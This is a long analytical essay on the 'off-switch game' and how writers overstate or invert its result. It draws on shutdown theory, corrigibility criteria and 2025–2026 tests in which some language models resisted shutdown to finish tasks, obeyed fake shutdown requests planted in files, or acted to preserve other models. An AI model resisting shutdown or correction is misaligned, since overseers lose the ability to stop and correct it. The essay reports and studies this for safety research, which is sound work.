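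Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with the worry that "many formulations of rational agents create strong incentives for self-preservation". They then report that a "traditional agent", which takes its reward function for granted, has an incentive to disable the off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. In the next sentence they propose making the robot uncertain how good the outcome is and having it treat the human's choice as evidence. Anyone who quotes only the result about the traditional agent, and leaves out the words about its reward function, makes the result seem to apply to all AI.

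A sentence in the introduction is even easier to misuse. The researchers write that turning off a very capable machine could be at least as hard as beating AlphaGo at Go. (AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, had beaten one of the world's best Go players in March 2016.) The sentence spells out what Omohundro's argument and Russell's coffee line suggest, and the researchers then build the game to check those informal arguments. Quoted out of context, it looks like a finding.

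The arguments hold for only some robots. If Alice is rational, Rob expects to gain 8 by asking her about the first hotel, so it leaves the switch alone. This case refutes the claim that every robot in the game resists shutdown.

The exception for a "perfectly rational" human can also mislead, because it suggests that a fixed-reward agent would resist only foolish people. The robot judges a human's choices by the reward it holds, so when that reward is wrong, the exception does not protect a sensible human. Suppose Rob is certain that a hotel is worth 10 to Alice, but it is next to a railway line and is really worth −10 to her. She is right to reject it. If Rob has learned that she rejects nine such hotels in ten, it treats those rejections as mistakes, calculates that Δ = −10 × 0.9 = −9, and books without asking.

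People could invert a later result in the same way. Garber and colleagues write that partial observability "introduces new incentives for an AI to disable its off-switch". But in their file example, Rob, the robot, doesn't ask Alice, the human, because she does better on average that way. They show that a helpful robot may sometimes have a reason to bypass even a rational human, not that it will.

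### How researchers cite the game

Some researchers report the game's result accurately, some cite the paper only as a work on shutdown, and some could report the opposite of its result. Accurate citations are easy to find in recent work, such as *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models respond to shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* cites Omohundro, Soares and colleagues, Russell's book and several later works, but not the off-switch game, for the claim that theory gives reasons to expect resistance. It lists the game separately, among proposals for "removing or counteracting these incentives".

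The philosopher David Thorstad divides the literature in a similar way in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He places the game among formal results that people have "used to argue against Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty", his term for the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a paper on changing a small language model's behaviour, describes the game as showing "how uncertainty about its objective can affect those incentives".

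These citations concern the game as a whole. For the half about fixed rewards, Wängberg and colleagues (June 2017) give a good summary. They write that a robot which is "too certain about what H wants", and knows that the human is irrational, will have less incentive to let her switch it off. This keeps both conditions. (They also say that Δ is positive when a certain robot faces a rational human, when in fact it is zero.)

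Their introduction is looser, and it comes closest to an inversion. They write that agents whose goals conflict with human interests "may even resist" people who try to change their utility functions or shut them down, and they cite the off-switch paper for the part about shutdown. But the robot in the game is trying to maximise Alice's utility and has no conflicting goal of its own. The citation omits the fixed reward and adds a conflict that isn't in the original model. Still, "may" softens the claim, and the introduction soon lists the game as a proposed solution, under the label "Uncertainty".

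Other researchers cite the paper only to show that people have discussed the subject. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains the sentence "A long-standing concern is that AI systems may resist shutdown", followed by six references. One is the off-switch paper, and another is a 1968 work by Clarke, presumably the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer turns on the crew who plan to disconnect it. Since a novel is not proof of how AI behaves, the list can only be a record of who has raised the concern. The argument that follows relies on Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Russell's coffee line, and does not use the game.

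A citation like this is accurate, but it can lead readers to reverse the paper's finding. A reader who sees "AI systems may resist shutdown" cited to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could easily assume that they found this. If that reader then writes a summary without opening the paper, the summary will probably omit the "may" and the other five references.

Much recent work on self-preservation in language models traces the idea to instrumental convergence, the argument that many different goals lead to the same subgoals. Examples are *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into whether AI systems scheme. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) compares laboratory results with predictions by Omohundro and Bostrom.

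None of these passages cites the game as proof that AI will resist shutdown. Claims that reverse the game's result in this way therefore seem rare in recent research papers, although the sample is small and most of the papers are by people who study AI safety. It gives no evidence about alignment surveys, policy reports or press coverage from 2017, when the off-switch paper was new. Readers who find the claim in one of those places can expect the paper's abstract to contradict it.

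### A theorem that does predict resistance

The claim may be rare partly because more suitable formal arguments for shutdown resistance exist. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, bases its discussion of systems that resist on theorems that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. It cites Russell for the opposite possibility, that machines uncertain about their objectives "will allow themselves to be switched off".

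In Thornley's model, as Thorstad describes it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, including that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. He proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause a press.

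This theorem doesn't apply to Rob, even though Rob does better when Alice doesn't press the switch. With the first hotel, Rob expects 30 on average if she allows the booking and 0 if she presses. But Rob can't get the 30 by blocking her, because she presses when the hotel is bad for her. If Rob stops her, the bad bookings go ahead along with the good ones, and the average falls to 10. In Thornley's model, the agent changes the probability of a press without changing what follows from a press or from its absence.

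Thorstad makes a related distinction using his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat it, but that preference doesn't determine what it does after he has asked. Rob's ranking changes in a similar way. Before Alice answers, booking is worth 10 and shutting down 0. After she presses the switch, booking is worth −20 on average, so Rob prefers to be off. Unlike a dog, which may obey out of habit or affection, Rob obeys only because Alice's answer gives it information about the hotel.

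### A conditional statement about an ideal agent

The off-switch paper's result about resistance is narrower than Thornley's theorem. If a robot is certain that its action is good for the human, and thinks she might stop it anyway, it expects to do better by bypassing her. This robot is an ideal agent that gives an exact probability to every possible value of U_a, computes expected utilities without error and always takes the best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived its behaviour with algebra and plotted the results. They didn't build a robot or observe an existing system.

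To turn the conditional into a prediction about a particular AI system, somebody would have to show several things about that system:

- It chooses between outcomes in roughly the way the model describes.
- It treats its objective as settled.
- It knows that it has an off switch and has some way round it.
- It expects a person to stop an action that it takes to be good.

If all of these conditions held, the result would be a good guide to what the system would do. Whether each one holds is a factual question about the system that can't be worked out from the mathematics.

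The researchers believe that the game's core insights extend to more complicated situations. But the insight they name, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, is advice to designers.

Thorstad raises a similar difficulty for the informal argument from self-preservation. Even if staying on would help with almost any single goal, a system may have several goals, including respecting what people want, and whether it resists then depends on how it weighs them. The argument needs further assumptions to show that AI would resist shutdown when its actions lead to catastrophe, because a catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals. The off-switch game gives a simple case of his first point, since Rob's only goal is Alice's utility, and for the first hotel he serves that goal best by leaving the switch alone.

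### What language models do when told to stop

In 2025 and 2026, several groups reported that some language models sometimes acted against instructions to shut down before they had finished a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) suggests a different explanation, that the models had received conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which took priority. In its tests, all three models complied every time once the instructions made the priority clear.

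Some authors treat the reports as support for theory. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), in a passage on "off-switch dynamics", says the results suggest that shutdown resistance "is not merely a theoretical artifact". This is partly fair as a comment on Omohundro, since some models did avoid being turned off, apparently to finish their work. Thorstad is more cautious, pointing out that the leading study gave the models no task in which they could do significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

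A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the models had reasoned just as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a model that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from one that training has given a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought that following instructions and protecting the current task fully explained the results. The commenter saw no real difference, because a capable system would notice that the same reasoning applies to nearly every task. They were arguing about Omohundro's prediction, and neither needed the off-switch game for the argument.

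Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, connect the game with the experiments more directly. They write that one can interpret a robot's decision not to defer "as evading interruptibility", and they set out the stages of a shutdown experiment with a language model in the same style as the stages of the game. This may help in analysing the experiments, but it assumes that the language model chooses as Rob does, which an experiment would have to establish.

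Without that assumption, researchers can't use the game to predict what these models will do. Rob's choice depends on the range of values it considers possible and on how often it expects Alice to make mistakes. To predict what a language model will do, researchers would need to know what inside it corresponds to these beliefs, if anything does. They don't know this, so they could explain resistance afterwards by assuming that the model was confident or the user unreliable, and compliance by assuming the opposite.

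Just as resistance is no evidence for the inverted retelling, full compliance is no evidence for the researchers' remedy, because a model can comply without being uncertain about its objective. A robot will switch itself off when told to if it is certain that carrying on would then leave the human worse off. The models that complied in the Google DeepMind tests may have been doing something like this, since their instructions told them exactly what mattered most.

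The timing also differs. Rob decides whether to defer to Alice before she answers, and if it does, it has to accept her decision. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the shutdown request has already arrived, and the model either stops or carries on. That resembles the option Neth considered, in which Rob hears Alice's answer and then chooses freely. The researchers note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would count as fully compliant in their tests. Rob also bypasses Alice before she can object when it acts at once, so a model could pass these tests and still behave like a robot that disables its switch.

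Some findings do resemble one feature of the game, in which a robot has no reason to wait for a button press that carries no information. Google DeepMind found that in a third of the cases where its main test model failed to comply, the model's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Biyani and colleagues let seven models check whether a request came from an authorised operator. On one set of programming tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B, the least compliant of the seven overall, failed to comply 11.7% of the time with the check available and 47.5% without it. Rob likewise has more reason to defer in the game when it knows that the answer comes from Alice.

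This resemblance is easy to overstate. The version with the check also told the models explicitly how to stop, which could have raised compliance by itself. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, complied slightly less often on those tasks when it could check. In recorded sessions with real software developers, about 61% of failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models then gave unfinished work as their reason. That sounds more like the coffee robot than like Rob, but Biyani and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons don't establish its underlying motivation.

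The same researchers also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. A model that obeys every shutdown request may look safe in a compliance test, but anyone who can write to a file it reads can shut it down. The off-switch game doesn't include this problem, because only Alice can press the switch.

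Some reported behaviour has no counterpart in the game. Fortune (2026) covered a University of California study in which language models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying patterns in human data, such as the urge to protect others, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Rob has no such aversion, and values survival, its own or anyone else's, only as a means to Alice's utility. If the models are copying human patterns, LeCun's point that AI never had to evolve a survival instinct is less reassuring for language models, which may pick up something similar from human writing.

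An experiment to test whether the game describes a real AI system would have to vary how sure the system is about what its user wants and how reliable the user is, as the game does. Researchers could then give the system a chance to go ahead before she can object. If it behaved like Rob, it would wait more often when it was less sure and when she was more reliable. If it didn't, Theorem 1 would still be true, because it is mathematical, but there would be good reason to stop using the game as a model of that system.

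## The claim that the game solves the shutdown problem

The usual claim is that a machine unsure what a person wants will let her switch it off, because she knows her own goals best. This is correct for the first hotel, where Rob leaves the switch alone partly because it is unsure of Alice's taste. But the claim overstates the result by covering every uncertain machine. If Alice's answers mislead Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, it books the second hotel without asking her, even though it still isn't sure she would like the room.

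The reason given is also too simple. Alice has to know her goals, act on them, and know enough about the action to judge it. In the file example she knows exactly what she wants, but she can't see which code she is approving, so her answers about the legacy code are worse than Rob's guess.

### Where the conditions disappear

Critics of the game also leave out its conditions. In his abstract, Neth describes a model in which AI agents "always defer to humans because they are uncertain about our preferences". This omits the conditions that the human is rational and that the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, not merely how good it is. His introduction includes the phrase "under certain assumptions", so the abstract is shorthand.

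The shorthand still affects Neth's argument. He takes the game to be meant to show that designers needn't worry about the details of the robot's beliefs, because the robot will defer whatever it believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't promise that. Their plots show robots that act without asking when they are confident and the human is error-prone, and the paper tells designers to represent uncertainty accurately. Neth's examples are a good reply to anyone who claims that the game guarantees deference, but the original paper had already reported that deference can fail.

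A 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten sets out the Berkeley group's case and concludes that, under plausible assumptions, "the AI will always let itself be turned off". As in Yudkowsky's example, the AI does better by letting people take over than by guessing which theory of what they want is right. If there are a thousand equally likely theories and acting on a wrong one gains nothing, a guess has an expected value of a thousandth of the attainable utility, so even clumsy people would do better. The conclusion also requires that the AI can't learn more by staying on, which the quotation omits. The post's author knows this and discusses Yudkowsky's sixth option immediately afterwards, but a reader who stops before then will come away with the overstated claim.

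Journalists who covered the paper in 2017 mostly wrote about robots with self-doubt. BGR had the boldest headline, *Messing With Robots' Self-Confidence Could Prevent The AI Apocalypse*, on an article about giving robots "built-in anxiety". Rob is unsure about one number, and it waits because Alice can tell it something about that number, not because it is anxious in the sense of being generally reluctant to act. If she answered at random, the same doubt would give Rob no reason to ask her.

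Templeton's article for the website Inverse, *Like Humans, Insecure Robots Are Easier to Control*, called insecurity "an essential element to keeping robots safe and predictable". It does say that robots should trust people's observations over their own "most of the time", which is a rough version of the condition on human error. But its subtitle, "The overly confident robots? They deactivated their own off-switches", reads like a laboratory result, although the work involved no robots. Gizmodo Australia wrote that the team had built its model to "put some data behind this idea", and ZME Science called the work an experiment, but it was a calculation about an ideal agent and produced no data about real ones. ZME Science did usefully caution that knowing doubt can help is different from knowing how much of it to build in.

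The eeDesignIt headline *Self-doubting robots override humans’ wishes* reverses the result, but the article itself correctly reports that too much self-confidence might lead robots to override people.

Several of these articles repeated an example of Hadfield-Menell's. According to Gizmodo Australia, he told *New Scientist* that Facebook's news feed was a perfect case of machine confidence gone wrong. ZME Science quotes him as saying that with this way of thinking, Facebook "might not have had such a problem with fake news". The proposed remedy was a less certain system that passes suspicious links to a human referee. That may be sensible, but the theorem doesn't support it, because Alice decides about her own hotel and a referee decides for somebody else. Asking the users might not have helped either, because the feed already showed them what it expected them to click on.

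### What Russell and his co-authors claimed

Russell has presented the result to many audiences, and his wording varies. His 2017 workshop slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, describe a human who "knows" (his quotation marks) the value function and "usually acts according to it". The robot then has an "incentive to ask questions first". This conclusion is modest and leaves room for human error.

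Russell is blunter on a slide from a later lecture, where he lists what optimal solutions to an assistance game do: "defer to human, ask permission, allow self to be switched off". The slide gives the robot's goal, its uncertainty and its source of evidence, but no condition on how well the human chooses. A speaker can add that condition aloud, but someone who reads only the slide sees an unconditional claim. The 2024 paper on private information that Russell co-wrote contains a counterexample. In its file example, the optimal policy has Rob run the legacy code without asking.

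TED's publicity for Russell's talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017) goes further than either set of slides. TED asks how people can harness superintelligent AI while "preventing the catastrophe of robotic takeover", then introduces Russell as someone working on "robots with uncertainty". Russell shouldn't be held to TED's publicity, but a reader could easily conclude that robots with uncertainty are the way to prevent a takeover.

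Russell is more careful in his book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Neth quotes, he calls the off-switch problem the core of controlling intelligent systems, and adds that if people can switch a machine off, "we may be able to control it in other ways too". Neth reads him as treating the game as an important step towards provably beneficial AI, which is a much weaker claim than calling it a solution. Russell also says the machine should give some probability, however small, to every preference a person could logically have, a condition that the retellings leave out.

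In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published in October 2022, Russell himself summarised the game by saying that, whatever the action is, the AI proposes it and waits unless it is already certain what the human will decide. This summary omits the assumption that the human is rational. If Alice's answers about the second hotel mislead Rob 2% of the time, Rob expects a yes about 88% of the time. Rob is therefore uncertain what she will decide, yet it books without asking.

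The phrase "provably beneficial" can also mislead because proving that people are better off on average with a machine than without it does not prove that they can stop it. Benefit and deference go together if the human never errs. If she does, a robot may do her more good by overruling her, as Milli and colleagues proved, so a provably beneficial robot could sometimes ignore its off switch.

Neth also has doubts about the word "provably". He argues that strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, lead to interesting guarantees that may not apply to the AI systems people build. Weak assumptions cover more systems, but very little can be proved from them. He allows that some set of assumptions in between might be "just right", but thinks people know too little about future AI to say whether such a set exists.

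In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim much less than people who retell their work. They call the game a "one-shot decision problem", describe uncertain systems as "a promising area for research", and write that their work is "far from the end of the story". They leave repeated decisions and wrong models to future work. They state both main conditions in their first numbered remark: the incentive to defer comes from uncertainty about the human's preferences and from the assumption that she is effective at acting on them.

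"The Off-Switch Game" overstates its result once, in its discussion of related work, where it says that treating the problem as an assistance game "naturally leads to corrigible incentives". Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, includes honesty, repairing safety measures and building obedient successors, and the game models none of these.

### The game against the five criteria

Soares and colleagues set five criteria for an agent that solves the shutdown problem. The game meets none of them without conditions.

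| Criterion | Does the robot in the game meet it? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| It shuts down when somebody presses the button | Under conditions | It takes the press as good evidence that its action is bad |
| It has no incentive to prevent a press | Under conditions | The human rarely errs, and knows or can learn what the robot knows |
| It has no incentive to cause a press | Under conditions | The human's answers are reliable enough to be worth having |
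| It builds only successors that obey shutdown | Not addressed | |
| It otherwise does its job | Under conditions | Its uncertainty matches the evidence |

The game's rules partly meet the first criterion, because a robot that has deferred must accept the answer. A robot that chooses to ask would also choose to obey, at least in a single round. Suppose Alice rejects the first hotel and her answers mislead Rob 10% of the time. Rob's estimate of the hotel's value falls from 10 to about −13, so it prefers to stop. It would want to book anyway only if her answers misled it more than about 31% of the time, and at that error rate it wouldn't have asked her. The two limits are the same whenever Rob's best guess favours acting, because asking is better than acting exactly when a "no" would change Rob's mind.

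The game contributes most to the second criterion. Disabling the switch is one way of acting at once, and Theorem 1 shows when Rob has no reason to do it. But there are other ways to prevent a press, such as misleading Alice into approving a proposal. A real system might be able to do this, but Rob can't, because its proposal always accurately describes what it will do.

The third criterion guards against an agent that wants to be off and frightens its programmers into pressing the button. That danger arises when designers reward the agent for shutting down. Rob gets no such reward, so it has nothing to gain by frightening Alice, but it may still switch itself off. With the pessimistic belief, which runs from −60 to 40, deferring to a rational Alice is worth 8. If her answers mislead Rob at a rate ε, the value falls to 8 − 26ε, which is negative once ε exceeds about 31%. Rob then switches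 itself off without consulting her. This is reasonable for a robot that expects to do harm and can't get a useful answer, but it means Rob does no work.

Nothing in the game corresponds to the fourth criterion, because Rob can't build anything. One could stretch the game by letting the proposed action be "build a helper that has no off switch". Under the usual conditions, Rob would then ask Alice before building it. Asking her is a check on the decision to build, but it doesn't make the helper obey anyone afterwards.

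The fifth criterion is hard to apply because it requires the agent to maximise an objective that the programmers wrote down, whereas Rob has only a belief about what Alice wants. If serving Alice well counts as the equivalent, a rational Alice considering a single proposal gets the best available result. When the robot has more actions to choose from, any doubt that designers add to strengthen its deference makes it less useful.

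Carey finds a way for his robot with the sign error to violate each of four criteria. For the fourth, he reinterprets the robot's route around the button as a choice to remove the parts that carry out a shutdown, which in effect turns the robot into a successor without a switch.

The game can cope with some errors in the robot's beliefs, but not the kind Carey's robot makes. Suppose the first hotel is really worth −30 to Alice. Rob's best guess of 10 is badly wrong, but Rob asks, Alice says no, and the switch works as intended. A wrong belief makes the switch fail when it makes Rob sure that the action is good, or makes Alice look less reliable than she is. The theorems don't rule out either error, because they take the robot's beliefs as given.

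The game also assumes a robot whose goal is already to serve Alice, and somebody would have to build that robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human to a company and the robot to an employee, except that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with its employer. In their account, conflict arises because nobody can specify a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation.

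The post on Astral Codex Ten reports doubts at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about whether anybody knows how to make an AI uncertain about what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning works in narrow settings. In one helicopter project, researchers wrote a model of flight with a few unknown numbers, and the program inferred them by watching a skilled pilot. But most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a system towards behaviour that scores well, and there is no obvious place in that process for an instruction such as "be uncertain about what people want". Yudkowsky makes the more general complaint that nobody knows how to tell an AI to maximise staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise.

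Russell answered that this is true, at most, of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, still uses old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky conceded that people can train systems that appear to pursue simple goals in artificial environments. He doubts that they can make such a system pursue actual paperclips rather than webcam images of them. Making a system pursue Alice's preferences is presumably harder.

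### Whether refusing to defer is a fault

The same post distinguishes two ways to make AI safe. One is to build what Yudkowsky and others call a sovereign, an AI so good that nobody would want to stop it. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which people can stop and redirect when it goes wrong. Much of the argument over the off-switch game comes from people judging it by different standards.

Defenders don't regard every refusal to defer as a failure. They think a self-driving car should refuse to let a toddler switch it off, for example. Astral Codex Ten gives a case where the robot should defer. A babysitting robot is programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays, but the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. A robot with a fixed instruction tries to go anyway, while one that treats her behaviour as evidence stays at home. Defenders want a robot that can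 recognise that the mother is very likely to be right and the toddler isn't.

The toddler example is only a reason not to give the child the switch. The car could still stop for a parent on the phone or for the company that runs it. The example also relies on the car recognising toddlers correctly. A car that mistook an adult for a toddler would hide the switch from somebody who ought to have it.

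Russell's answer to the worry about wrong beliefs is that designers should start the AI with a weak prior, which commits it to very little, and let it converge gradually. While there is more to learn, he wrote in the 2022 exchange, the AI will "choose cautious actions, ask permission, observe more". He also rejected the charge that having an AI learn preferences only moves the problem up a level, to writing the learning rule correctly. He compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing.

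Yudkowsky counted this as progress towards a sovereign, but not towards a working off switch. He wrote that if the programmers had left out one line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it.

A footnote by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggests a partial reply that neither man used in the published exchange. Even a robot that knows exactly what a person wants can need an off switch, because she may know a fact that it doesn't. Suppose Rob knows that a quiet room is worth 50 to Alice and a noisy one −30, and thinks there is a one in four chance of building work next door. Booking is worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 30 = 30. If Alice knows whether there is building work, she can stop a noisy booking, so asking her is worth 0.75 × 50 = 37.5. Rob gains 7.5 by deferring even though it is certain about her goals. The reply weakens as the robot gets better at finding things out, since Rob wouldn't need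 to ask Alice if it could telephone the hotel.

Carey thinks the defenders ask for too much. He accepts that the theorems apply if the designers have made no errors. But the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and nobody can compute probabilities over every possible world and set of values. Designers will use shortcuts, and each one would have to be free of bugs and let the robot learn the right things in all future circumstances. Otherwise, he writes, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Russell also asks in his book for the robot to be uncertain about everything that could matter, with some probability on every possible preference. He offers this as a principle for designers, and Carey gives reasons to expect that they won't meet it.

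Neth's view is closer to Russell's than his paper's title suggests. He thinks his criticisms are compatible with the broad idea of teaching machines what people want as the machines operate, though he says the idea needs more solid foundations.

The two sides disagree about whether the robot's model of people is reliable enough for it to overrule them. Suppose it does so only when it is convinced that they are mistaken, and that each time they gain 1 if its model is sound and lose 100 if it isn't. Overruling them is then worthwhile on average only if the model is sound more than 100 times in 101, or about 99% of the time. The designers have to make that estimate themselves, because the robot's confidence comes from the model they are worried about.

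The example of a self-driving car favours the defenders, because the designers can test the model over many journeys and obeying a child who presses the button on a motorway could be disastrous. The shutdown problem, though, is about new systems that are more capable than the people running them. The critics have the better argument there, because nobody has a test record to rely on and the loss may be irreversible. Hadfield-Menell's caution to Filan about building today's systems this way also supports the critics.

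### What rival proposals require

Other proposals try to make shutdown work without relying on the agent's opinion of the person at the switch. In the indifference approach, designers adjust the agent's rewards so that it expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. Carey points out that an exactly indifferent agent has no preferred action, and that making it defer in every tie would undermine the purpose of letting it act on its own.

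*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, requires a learning method to end up with the same best behaviour as if nobody had ever interrupted it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard it as complementary to their work, because it deals with how interruptions affect learning, not whether the agent would allow them. Thornley's proposal for shutdownable agents requires the agent to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so that it won't give up anything to delay or hasten shutdown.

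## How to check and word a claim about the game

Writers who cite the off-switch paper usually have room for only one of the two sides of its result. A writer arguing that shutdown is a problem can quote the abstract's sentence about agents with a fixed reward, and one proposing a remedy can quote the sentence about uncertainty. Both quotations would be accurate, but they would give readers opposite ideas of the paper.

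The split also loses a condition that applies to both sides. The abstract mentions the human's rationality only in the sentence about fixed rewards, so anyone who uses only the other sentence drops that condition without noticing. Rewording often adds another error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a robot "needs to be uncertain" to want its off switch to work. Rewriting this as "An uncertain robot will let people switch it off" turns a requirement into a guarantee.

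### How conditions get lost

Many citations give background rather than report a finding. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, showed 2,648 researchers a real passage that cited one of their own articles, and asked what the citation was for and whether it was appropriate. The researchers classed 47% of the citations as background. They thought 27% of these oversimplified their article, compared with 15% of the citations that drew on it for methods or data. A background sentence only has to name a subject, so the conditions on a finding are the easiest part to leave out.

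In the survey, 16.6% of the researchers rejected the citation as inappropriate. Only 1.6% said their article contradicted the claim it was cited for, while 29.5% said it partly supported the claim. Similarly, retellings of the game often leave out conditions, but outright reversals are hard to find. The survey is limited because only about 2% of the people invited took part, and four fifths of those worked in the health or life sciences.

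Researchers who check other people's citations find comparable rates. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source, with no improvement since the 1980s. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and put the error rate at 25%. According to Times Higher Education, the citations came evenly from five prestigious journals, including *Nature* and *Science*.

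None of these studies gives a figure for the off-switch paper, and an average is a poor guide to any single paper. Wakeling and colleagues list earlier studies that each checked the citations of one work. The error rates range from 7.8%, for a guideline on brain imaging, to 98%, for a commentary on a scale that doctors use to judge the quality of medical studies. The commentary opposed using the scale in systematic reviews, but nearly everyone who cited it indirectly presented it as supporting that use. The opposite of what a paper argues can therefore become its usual reading, although nobody has shown that this happened to the off-switch paper.

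A closer parallel to omitting the game's conditions is the way publications cited a short 1980 letter, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received narcotics. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) recount in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* that the letter had been cited more than 600 times by 2017, and that fewer than one in five of the citing publications mentioned the hospital setting. Without that restriction, the letter appeared to show that opioid prescriptions were safe in general.

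Writers also copy citations from one another. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, used repeated misprints in reference lists as evidence, because several people are unlikely to make the same misprint independently. They admit that somebody could copy a reference and still read the paper. Their later *Theory of citing* (2011) gives stronger evidence from a passage by the writer Ortega that Cole and Cole had distorted. Two other researchers looked at seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and found that six repeated every distortion. The sample is tiny, but anyone who had checked the original would have seen different words.

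Chen and colleagues measured how this affects meaning by comparing about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same source. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediary, an earlier paper that had cited that source. A program scored how closely each citing sentence matched the original claim, on a scale from 1 to 5. The papers with an intermediary scored 0.06 lower. That is a small effect, and the researchers caution that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a citation is wrong. They also report lower scores for citations of older papers and for citations across fields. Both apply to the off-switch paper, which is ten years old and is cited by philosophers and writers on governance as well as computer scientists.

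Authors seldom correct such errors. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 46% of respondents had come across an inappropriate citation of their work and done nothing, and only 11% had ever taken action. So readers, and anyone else who wants to cite the work, have to do the checking. Baethge and Jergas advise authors to read the paper and not to quote from its abstract. This is especially good advice for the off-switch paper, because its abstract doesn't mention how much human error the robot can tolerate, or that the human is the robot's only source of information.

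### One argument cited three times

Omohundro's 2008 paper, Russell's line about fetching the coffee, and the introduction to the off-switch paper all contain the same argument that machines will resist being switched off, so a writer who cites all three has only one independent support for that claim. Omohundro made the argument, Russell restated it with coffee in place of chess, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeated both versions before setting out their model. Citing Soares and colleagues doesn't add another support for this purpose, because the off-switch paper describes their work as an initial step towards formalising Omohundro's arguments.

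Three independent arguments for a claim should make a reader more confident than one argument with three citations. Suppose that each argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and that any one sound argument would be enough to support the claim. The chance that at least one of three independent arguments is sound is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If a writer has only one argument, the chance is still 70%, even with three citations for it.

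Claims are inflated this way in other fields too. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Greenberg, which found that chains of approving citations in biomedical research had turned hypotheses into accepted facts without direct evidence.

Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper adds to Omohundro's conclusion by showing which robots it applies to. But the corollary also assumes a machine that maximises expected utility, so it can't be evidence that real machines do. Thornley's theorem, which starts from different assumptions, and the shutdown tests on language models provide separate support, each with its own weaknesses.

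An accurate passage credits each work with its own contribution: "Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed, in a simple model, that a machine can lose this reason if it is unsure whether its action is good and expects people to choose well."

### Five questions to ask

Most of the mistakes come to light if a reader puts five questions to any sentence that cites the game:

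1. Is the agent's reward fixed or uncertain?
2. How reliable is the human?
3. Can the agent learn what she wants in some other way?
4. Is the verb "has an incentive" or "will"?
5. Is the claim about a model or about a system that somebody has built?

A claim about "AI" or "robots" in general will be wrong about some of them, because it covers both agents with fixed rewards and agents with uncertain ones. "Uncertain" is also too vague by itself, since the agent has to be unsure whether the action is good or bad.

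"Provided that people are mostly rational" is too weak a condition for claiming that the robot will let a person switch it off. A robot that is confident its action is good will defer only if the person makes very few mistakes, and even a rational person may lack relevant information.

Whether the agent can learn elsewhere matters most for claims about the future. The theorems cover only one decision, so a writer who claims that a machine will keep accepting correction for years needs further argument.

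An incentive can be tiny, so writing that an agent "will" act on it assumes that the agent calculates perfectly and that nothing outside the model changes its choice. Changing "will" to "may" weakens the claim but doesn't supply a missing condition. Someone who reads "an AI may resist shutdown" still doesn't know which AI or when.

The last question catches words such as "experiment", "tested" and "the robots did", which don't fit a paper made up of calculations.

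The sentences on the left of this table are invented, but each contains a mistake that is easy to make.

| Invented sentence | Verdict | What decides it | Corrected wording |
|---|---|---|---|
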